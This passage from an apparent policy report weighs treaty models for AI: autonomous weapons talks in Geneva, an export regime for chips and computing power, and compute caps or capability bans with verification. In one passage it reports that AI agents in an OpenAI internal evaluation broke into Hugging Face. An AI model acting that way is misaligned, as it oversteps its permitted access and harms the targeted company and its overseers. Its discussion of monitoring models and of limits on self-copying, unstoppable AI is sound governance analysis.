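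China's position is less clear. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which does not commit it to a date. In The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". India has shown some movement, but not a commitment to binding rules. It opposed the first resolution and abstained on the second, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and it was not among the five opponents in 2026.

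### The vote and the Geneva conference

The First Committee's latest resolution, adopted on 29 October 2026, called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and the states abstaining included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had asked states only to complete the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, so the firmer request lost almost no support.

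The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide whether to negotiate. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Both plans would have produced a draft binding protocol.

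Russia held up the conference on its first morning by refusing to accept the agenda. It objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, taking part in the debate, and demanded that they speak only at the end. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The dispute forced delegates to continue in informal meetings and prevented the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*.

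The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Russia and the other opponents of binding rules prevented a commitment to a treaty, but they did not stop the talks. The previous mandate, quoted in the UN's *Provisional agenda*, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group must now write the instrument itself, which is a small step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The ICRC regretted a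 missed opportunity. Thöni expects the work to clarify which of these weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The two-tier approach has survived, though the ban may just repeat existing law.

### Did giving up a complete ban win over a military power?

None of the five states in the table has so far agreed to negotiate a binding two-tier treaty, and the United States and Israel now oppose resolutions that they previously let pass. China comes closest, as the Guardian lists it among the states that expressed support for or openness to a new protocol, but it abstained in October.

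The votes are an imperfect test of the two-tier approach. The American government changed in 2025, and the resolutions became more demanding as negotiations came nearer, so a state could have turned against the resolutions without changing its view of the weapons. Nobody knows how these governments would have responded if campaigners had kept asking for a complete ban. But their main stated objection is to new binding law, and replacing some prohibitions with restrictions does not address it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reported that at separate UN talks on military AI in 2026, Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures".

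The compromise may have done more to win over other governments. By August 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries that had at some point supported a binding instrument. Five years earlier, Coyle had counted about 60 that supported a ban. Some of the increase probably reflects the spread of military AI in Ukraine and the Middle East, and governments can endorse an unspecified instrument more easily than a ban. About 100 countries still supported binding rules at the conference itself, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

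Reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. The Guardian lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, which preferred a non-binding agreement. France reportedly tried to build support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, which might explain why it appears on both lists. If so, the two-tier approach has at least kept some arms-producing countries between the two camps.

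### Three ways forward

One option is to continue by consensus. All five powers belong to the convention, so an instrument they accepted could apply to the armies most likely to use these weapons. The United States told the November conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, so agreement on some minimum is possible. But the September cuts show what states give up to reach consensus, and the convention has not produced a new restriction on a weapon in 30 years. Delay is also a risk. When states agreed on an earlier mandate running to 2026, Stop Killer Robots suspected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the mandate's length was meant to keep work from developing in the General Assembly.

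Article 8 of the convention offers another way to start negotiations, which does not require unanimity. A state can propose a protocol, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of the parties agree, which currently means 65. By September, 70 parties had supported moving to negotiations, although not necessarily by this route. The conference must adopt protocols in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus. So Russia could not stop the conference from opening, but it might be able to block the adoption of a protocol.

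Supporters of a treaty could seek a vote in the UN General Assembly. They could ask it to open its own negotiations, or wait until 2028 and bring it the expert group's text, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did with their draft after consensus failed in 2013. Either route would remove the veto and let states outside the convention take part. Circumstances are less favourable now, because the United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. Some of the 163 states that voted for negotiations would also probably reject a binding text. An Assembly treaty might therefore have many parties but few of the leading developers of autonomous weapons. Even so, a credible threat of a vote could discourage obstruction in Geneva, and supporters would lose little by preparing for one now.

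**Negotiating among willing states** would probably be the quickest route to a strong treaty, including a ban on weapons that target people. Bonnie Docherty, now an adviser to Human Rights Watch, said in Geneva that states can agree treaties in 15 months. As with the earlier bans, each member could restrain its own army without waiting for the main military powers, but it would have to accept limits that a potential enemy did not. Five European states have just left the Mine Ban Treaty for a similar reason, and Ukraine and its neighbours would be hard to recruit.

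Such a treaty would also depend on stigma to influence outsiders, and stigma works best when others can see the forbidden act. A mine in the ground is visible evidence, but public information about a drone strike does not always establish how far a human was involved, according to Anews. Observers already disagree about whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon. AFP cites reports that Russia has done so in Ukraine, while experts told the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence of this yet. A ban on weapons that target people would be somewhat easier to monitor than a general duty of human control, since investigators could at least examine what a captured weapon's software was built to recognise.

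## What would an AI agreement modelled on the Arms Trade Treaty control, and what would it miss?

An AI agreement modelled on the Arms Trade Treaty would make governments assess exports of AI technology and refuse some of them. It would suit advanced chips best, because they are physical goods that some governments already license. It would not cover what a company trains and runs in its own country, where some of the most serious risks could arise.

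Few authors have looked to the treaty as a model for AI. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) lists the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the physics laboratory CERN and the UN's climate panel as popular candidates for a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements, but not the Arms Trade Treaty. A draft AI treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The closest precedent is the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, which uses the Arms Trade Treaty as a case study for cyber security. The application to AI that follows is therefore this report's own.

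### What would count as a transfer?

The Arms Trade Treaty governs goods that cross borders, but a foreign customer can use an AI system that never leaves the seller's building.

| What the customer gets | Who could license it | Can a government track it? | US controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The exporting country | Fairly well until delivery, less well after resale | Licences for more than 40 countries, and for Chinese companies anywhere |
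| Rented computing power | The country hosting the data centre, or the one that supplied its chips | Through the data centre's customer records | Licence above a threshold if the customer comes from China or another restricted country |
| Remote access to a model | The developer's home country | Through accounts and logs, unless the customer uses an intermediary | Partial, through the rule on computing power |
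| Model weights | The developer's home country | Poorly, because a copy is only a file | No specific control |
| Technical help | The expert's home country | Poorly | Limits on Americans' dealings in advanced chips |

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences. By autumn 2026 it required them for shipments to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also required them for companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, wherever those companies operated.

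Apart from Macau, these restricted countries come from the American list of arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of them, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. American chip controls are therefore already directly linked to arms control, although through one country's embargo list rather than a treaty.

Controls on shipping chips left a large gap for companies that could rent computing power instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, while Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of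 selling such access. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology.

A BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from the restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. BIS gives "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason, and diversion is also one of the Arms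 Trade Treaty's main concerns.

The rule is stricter than the treaty about what happens after delivery. If a data centre abroad starts using its chips to serve restricted customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator did not import the chips. The Arms Trade Treaty only encourages an exporting state to reassess a licence when it learns something new.

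American law may not allow all of this. The law firm WilmerHale's commentary *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already covered some rented computing, which surprised companies that had read them differently. An international agreement could avoid this dispute by listing remote access as a form of transfer from the start.

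Remote access to a model is easier to control than a rifle in one respect, because the developer keeps the model and can close a customer's account. A government could license the service and require the developer to check its larger customers, since it could not assess millions of users one by one. The November rule already covers some of this activity. It applies when a data centre's customer trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

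American policy on model weights has moved the other way. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models (Mondaq's *New export control rule regulates global diffusion of artificial intelligence*). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the export category for weights. Existing multilateral export controls do not clearly fill the gap, since according to SIPRI it is open to interpretation whether they apply to AI algorithms, training data and models.

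Technical help is the least developed category. The US rules of 2022 restricted what American citizens and companies could do in the advanced chip trade worldwide, even when no product under US export controls was involved, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Those limits cover chips and supercomputers, but not advice on training a model. A government could require a licence for a consulting contract, but it could hardly monitor every conversation between engineers.

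### A licence for 20,000 chips

If governments adapted Articles 6 and 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty to AI, the new Article 6 would forbid any transfer that broke a UN Security Council measure or another treaty. It would also forbid a transfer if the government knew the buyer would use the AI to commit crimes against humanity, attack civilians or make biological weapons.

The new Article 7 would require governments to assess the risk of serious human rights violations and of cyberattacks on essential civilian services. It would also need a criterion that the Arms Trade Treaty lacks, the risk that a developer loses control of its own model. The treaty's criteria mostly concern people who misuse weapons, but an AI system could cause serious harm that its owner never intended.

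A company applies to export 20,000 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, to a cloud provider abroad. The order is about 27 times the American threshold. The buyer plans to train a model in the national language, support hospital research and rent out the remaining capacity. The country's interior ministry owns a fifth of the buyer and has used facial recognition to find and jail peaceful protesters.

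**Prohibitions.** No UN embargo or other treaty forbids the sale, so the official checks what her government knows. Control Arms (2026) advises that the Arms Trade Treaty binds the state as a whole, so officials must gather the relevant information reasonably available across the state. In an AI case, that would include the files of the intelligence services and any government body that tests models. She finds no plan to commit the listed crimes, but the buyer refuses to identify a customer that will rent a third of the cluster.

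Under the Arms Trade Treaty's wording, governments could disagree about what this refusal means, because some think that "knowledge" covers only what a state actually knows. Under the clearer American rule, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. An AI agreement with the same presumption would stop the sale, so the buyer names the customer, a firm that trains models for foreign clients, and the assessment continues.

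**Risk assessment.** The official estimates a 50 per cent chance that the ministry will use the cluster to help jail protesters, and a 2 per cent chance that one of the firm's clients will train a model that helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the second risk would be far less certain than those of the first.

To mitigate the risks, the buyer agrees to bar the ministry from the cluster and to check the firm's clients. The seller will deliver the chips in batches of 5,000, with an audit of how the buyer has used each batch before the next is sent. The official lowers her estimates to 30 per cent and 1 per cent. Staged delivery gives the exporter more leverage than a promise would, but only until the last batch arrives.

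If the agreement copied the phrase "overriding risk" without defining it, governments with the same evidence could reach different decisions. A government that followed the Swiss reading could approve the sale, because it would have to refuse only if harm was more likely than not. One that followed New Zealand's reading would probably refuse, because a 30 per cent chance of helping to jail protesters is a substantial risk.

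A government that weighed harm against benefits could decide either way, depending on which benefits it counted. The Arms Trade Treaty refers to the contribution that arms make to peace and security. Hospital research and economic growth do not obviously qualify, although they are the main reasons to buy the chips. An exporter could argue that the sale strengthens security by tying the buyer to the exporter's technology instead of a rival's. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to say whether such arguments count.

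All these readings have difficulty with a small chance of a very large harm. Suppose the ministry would jail 500 people, while the pathogen would kill 100,000. The expected harms are:

- 0.30 × 500 = 150 people jailed;
- 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 people killed.

The second figure is larger and concerns a worse outcome, but officials applying a test based only on probability would almost ignore it. This weakness is tolerable for rifles, because one sale rarely threatens so many people, but it matters more for AI. An agreement could address it by requiring officials to consider severity as well as likelihood, though their estimates would still be very rough.

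Governments might not agree on a common threshold, but the agreement could at least require each of them to publish its own, so that outsiders could check decisions against it. GCSP's *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* already recommends a transparent threshold for refusing exports under the Arms Trade Treaty.

The licence would matter more for chips than it does for most arms. The United Nations text of Article 7 requires authorisations to be detailed and issued before the export. A chip licence could name the site, the number of chips and the largest customers, so that a later change of use would be easier to recognise. It should also count the chips at connected sites together, as the American rule does. Otherwise the buyer could split the 20,000 chips into 27 orders, each below a threshold of 750.

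### Training and use at home

The Arms Trade Treaty leaves states free to make and own arms, and an AI agreement modelled on it would leave them free to train and use models at home. This gap would be more serious for AI. Most countries import their major weapons, so export licences affect many armies, but an AI developer can build and use a powerful model without selling it to anyone.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule on transfers would not have applied, because OpenAI was using its own system and there was no foreign buyer for an official to assess.

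Drafters could broaden the definition of a transfer to include a developer's decision to start using a new model internally. American export law already counts some changes of use inside a foreign country as transfers. But under that broader definition, each government would be licensing its own companies' work at home, which is domestic regulation and would meet different opposition. States that accepted checks on their exports might not accept international rules on their laboratories.

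Hatz describes a 2024 plan called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate frontier models at home, share the benefits of AI widely and together restrict exports of essential inputs to states that stayed out. The plan would cover much of what a rule on transfers alone misses, but it would require far more of governments than the Arms Trade Treaty does.

Without such commitments, an agreement on transfers would put most of its burden on importing countries. A state with its own chip makers and AI companies could judge other countries' plans while its own companies trained models without a licence. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality. According to Chesterman, the UN estimated in 2024 that only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives and a hundred others belonged to none.

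The American controls would also be hard to turn into a treaty like the Arms Trade Treaty. That treaty requires an "objective and non-discriminatory" assessment, but the American rules single out companies by where they are headquartered and are partly meant to preserve a technological advantage over China. An AI treaty modelled on it would require an exporter to judge a Chinese hospital's order by the same criteria as a British one, which would be a large change for Washington. It is also unclear whether the American or Chinese government would want an agreement.

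### Published weights

A licensing official judges a particular buyer, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. The official could treat publication as an export to everyone and consider what the most dangerous recipient would do. If the model could cause a disaster in the wrong hands, the official would nearly always refuse a licence, so licensing would work much like a ban on publishing such models.

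Publication is also irreversible. An exporter that learns of abuse can withhold the next shipment of chips, and a developer can close an account, but neither can recall weights that others have already copied. Any control therefore has to come before publication, when the least is known about how people will use the model. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by exempting published weights, but any developer willing to publish could then have easily bypassed its controls.

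Diversion is also harder to detect with model weights than with rifles, because a thief can copy the weights without removing the original.

### Who would check the official's assessment?

No outside body reviews export decisions under the Arms Trade Treaty, and an AI agreement that copied this would rely on governments to judge sales by companies they may want to succeed. Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspection powers have been vital to the IAEA and to the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues expect any international AI agreement to need verification.

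Self-assessment does less damage in a treaty that regulates exports than in one that bans a secret weapon, because exports leave invoices and shipping records. It would still let a government approve a doubtful sale and keep its reasoning private. The British and Dutch cases over fighter jet parts suggest that domestic courts can expose some of that reasoning, but only in countries whose courts hear such claims.

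An international body could partly check the chip trade by comparing the exports that sellers report with the imports that buyers report, and asking about any difference. The Arms Trade Treaty's reports match poorly because many large importers are not parties. The comparison could work better for chips if the main suppliers and the countries with large data centres all took part. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such figures would help to show where the chips are, but would reveal little about what anyone trains on them, which is much harder to verify.

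### Why licensing might still be useful

Despite these gaps, an agreement on transfers could build on existing controls. BIS already assesses chip exports, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires its 118 parties to run national control systems for arms. Governments could add chips to these systems. Many would need new expertise, because officials who can assess a shipment of rifles may not know what a tenant could do with a third of a computing cluster.

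Licensing also allows a lawful trade to continue, so industry may have a reason to support it. British arms makers backed the Arms Trade Treaty partly because it could impose rules similar to their own on foreign competitors. American chip companies might see the same advantage in an AI treaty, since US controls do not bind every rival.

Their record so far is not encouraging. Nvidia called the January 2025 rule "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would waste America's technological lead, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia was reacting to one government's rule, which does not show how it would respond to an agreement that also covered its competitors. But Nvidia already leads its market, so it has less to gain from equal rules than British arms makers had.

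A licensing agreement can also change as the technology does. BIS substantially revised its 2022 controls within about a year, and in 2026 it set a threshold less than half the limit below which the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted small orders. Frequent revision is useful because an exceptional chip may soon become ordinary.

Revising a control list is much harder for a group of states than for one government. The Wassenaar Arrangement of exporting states decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates. The Arms Trade Treaty offers a better design, because it sets a minimum that national lists may exceed and allows amendment by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. An AI agreement could put its chip thresholds in a technical annex that a majority could update, though an outvoted state might then leave.

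The best argument for the model is that chip exporters may have leverage that arms exporters lack. A customer refused a rifle can usually find another seller, but the most advanced chips depend on a supply chain with few alternatives. Hatz finds that several proposals treat this supply chain as a chokepoint, much as nuclear controls treat the material for a bomb. The United States already uses this leverage. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that it has warned that countries tolerating evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions or further licence requirements. The Arms Trade Treaty has no comparable penalty. But the same pressure gives restricted countries a reason to make their own chips, which would not need an export licence if they were used in the country that made them.

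## What would a ban on the most dangerous AI require?

A ban could cover AI models that a company trains and runs in its own country, which export licences miss. Governments would first have to agree on what to ban. They would also need a way to detect breaches inside data centres, and would need the United States and China, whose companies develop most frontier models, to take part. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on how capable AI may become.

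### What would governments forbid?

Governments could forbid particular uses of AI, AI with dangerous capabilities, or training that takes more than a set amount of computing. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that scientists, former political leaders and others launched at the United Nations in September 2025, covers uses and capabilities. Its examples of red lines include mass surveillance, AI control of nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. Its backers asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 and left them to work out verification and penalties.

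Others want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban it permanently in the United States and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports. On the same day Andrea Miotti, who had helped draft an AI treaty in 2023, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for "another warning shot".

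Miotti's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, along with any model whose training takes more than a fixed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a conditional treaty that would use a computing threshold only to select models for government AI safety institutes to examine. States would have to pause any of those models that posed an unacceptable risk.

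Two leading companies made their own proposals at the end of November 2026. The table includes them for comparison, though one is an outline for legislation and the other is a set of principles for industry standards.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Trigger | Who would check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines appeal (2025) | Chosen uses and capabilities | The use or capability itself | Left to governments | Left to governments |
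| Compute cap (2023 draft) | Developing, possessing or using models above the cap, and human-level AI | 10²⁴ operations in training | States report their own hardware, and negotiate an inspection agency later | Parties report suspects to the UN Security Council |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | Continuing with a model judged too risky | A computing threshold, then audits | National AI safety institutes and accredited auditors | States pause the model |
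| Anthropic's chief executive (2026) | Advancing without meeting safety thresholds | Risk assessments and tests | Independent testers and evaluators inside companies | Government can block the model |
| OpenAI (2026) | Passing a capability threshold without safeguards | Perplexity and other tests | Not named | Not named |

The conditional treaty is hard to classify as a ban or as regulation. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which would forbid every large model until its developer had made a case for it. They also write that states should pause a model if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would allow the model until someone had shown a danger. Drafters would have to choose between the two wordings, because when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often would be, the first stops the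 model and the second lets it proceed.

A ban on superintelligence also needs a clearer definition of what it prohibits. The 2023 draft defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains", so officials would have to list the domains and decide how many count as most. The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty had an easier task, because they could define a mine by what sets it off. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and under that usage the ban would cover all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to use the term.

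### Why a computing cap ages

A computing cap is the clearest about what it limits, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers can count these operations or estimate them from the number of chips and how long they ran. The 2023 draft sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations, a one followed by 24 zeros, and requires states to regulate models above 10²¹. Scholefield and colleagues note that European Union law treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk. The draft would ban models trained with just over a tenth of that amount.

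The cap is low by current standards. The buyer in the export example wanted 20,000 chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at 40 per cent of full speed, the calculation would be:

- 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second;
- 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

Even a cluster of 750 such chips, roughly the size at which the American rule on rented computing starts to apply, would reach the cap in about 39 days. Developers passed this size years ago. Because the draft forbids possession and use as well as development, they would have to withdraw models that people already use, though they could not recall weights they had already published.

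The draft also has a technical gap because it counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, which are faster to process, so a literal reading would exclude much of that training. A better definition could easily fix this.

Progress in training methods is a more lasting problem. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the cap, and that better methods each year halve the computing needed to produce it. After three years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁴ operations and stay within the law. Cheaper chips also let more companies afford a training run near the cap, which gives inspectors more sites to watch.

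The 2023 draft requires its parties to review the cap in Geneva at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice that such thresholds may need revision every couple of months, which is far faster than treaty conferences usually work. The EU partly avoids the problem by letting the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in parliament.

A committee would still need a reason to choose one threshold over another. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model achieves a given score on broad tests with less computation than before. This would make their cap depend partly on tests, although they chose computation as the trigger because tests cannot catch dangers that nobody has thought of. The compromise is reasonable, because the tests would only measure how fast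 methods improve. It would be difficult politically, because every reduction would outlaw previously legal models.

Counting only the computing used in initial training also misses later improvements, because developers can train a finished model further or let it compute for longer before it answers. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether a threshold should include this later computing. Leaving it out would reward developers for moving work from initial training to later stages, but including it would require inspectors to monitor a model for as long as it is developed or used.

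### Who runs the tests?

A capability threshold targets the danger more directly, but the only way to find out what a model can do is to test it. Developers run many of these tests. They know their models best and can often get better performance out of them than outsiders can. But they also have a commercial reason not to discover that a product is too dangerous to sell, so many researchers want independent evaluations.

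The tests are also imprecise. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result considerably. The UK's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a poor score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring but a good score proves little, because a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing experiments, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

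A poor score on a capability test is reassuring only if the model showed its full ability, which has become less safe to assume. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The company therefore proposes that developers show they can monitor their models before those models pass the first capability threshold.

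OpenAI favours using perplexity to set the thresholds, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Anyone with access to the model and the test text can recalculate the figure, which makes it harder to dispute than a judgement about danger.

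A model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, depends on the text used and on how the model divides words into pieces. A treaty that used this measure would need a common method and a secret set of texts that no developer had used for training. Perplexity is also a poor guide to some specific dangers, because further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

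Independent testers would reduce the conflict of interest, and the conditional treaty would give public institutes access to a model's internal workings. But Scholefield and colleagues note that security rules may prevent an institute from running the most sensitive tests on foreign models. In that case, an American institute would test American models, a Chinese body would test Chinese ones, and each country would have to accept the other's results. This is stronger than self-assessment under the Arms Trade Treaty, but a government that wanted its own companies to win could still influence the test results.

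### Detecting a secret training run

Inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than a cache of mines. It uses a lot of electricity, gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect, and needs chips that pass through customs. But a company can use the same chips for a forbidden training run or for answering customers' questions.

Scholefield and colleagues rank four ways of checking compliance by how feasible they are now: customs and financial records are the easiest, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and monitoring devices built into chips. This order is awkward for a ban because the easiest methods show where the chips are but reveal less about what they are used for than the harder methods do.

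Al Ramiah and colleagues would use hardware to prevent breaches as well as detect them. A chip might stop after a set number of operations unless its owner obtained a new licence, or might connect only to a fixed group of other chips. No weapons ban has had a comparable tool, since a government cannot build treaty enforcement into a landmine. But several of these mechanisms are not ready for use, and states would have to replace or modify the chips already in service.

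The 2023 draft would require less at first. Its parties would report the size and location of their own large clusters and promise to negotiate over access for independent evaluators. A party that suspected someone of developing a forbidden system would report the suspicion to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so either could block action over a training run on its own territory.

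The conditional treaty relies on each state to stop its own developers, and Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a penalty for a government that refuses. The bans on mines and cluster munitions also have weak formal enforcement, yet most members have obeyed them. But a member that secretly keeps a few thousand mines does limited damage, while advocates support an AI ban because they fear that one system could cause a catastrophe.

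Compliance with a ban on particular uses would be even harder to check. In November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second wording might not cover a single drone strike, which the first would. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance.

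### Could an AI ban acquire a stigma?

The banned weapons carried a stigma because people could see their victims. A ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or make a pathogen could draw on the horror that people already feel about those weapons. The public feels no such horror about a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which harms nobody by itself and may result in a product that millions of people like.

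Superintelligence falls somewhere between the two. Some of the people building AI now describe it in terms that could help stigmatize it. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, warned in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

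Trump's language makes a stigma harder to build. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States was proud to be "the world leader in superintelligence". Even if he meant AI in general, it is hard to attach shame to something a president presents as a national achievement. A strong stigma might not form until there is a disaster that people can clearly blame on AI.

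### What Washington and Beijing accepted

The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. A binding ban would be the kind of rule he rejected.

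The American government has accepted cooperation with China that does not restrict American companies. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Straits Times 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

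These steps could still help governments agree on a limit. Using similar tests would make it easier to settle on a threshold, and an incident channel might give them shared evidence of danger. However, the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A cap would require the United States to stop extending that lead.

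China speaks more favorably of international rules than the United States does. Xi has called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation", and he offers to help developing countries build their own systems. But he also promotes open-source AI and has proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A ban on dangerous capabilities would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models. China's support for global governance is therefore weak evidence that it would accept such a ban, though it leaves more room for negotiation than the American position.

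### What the companies accepted

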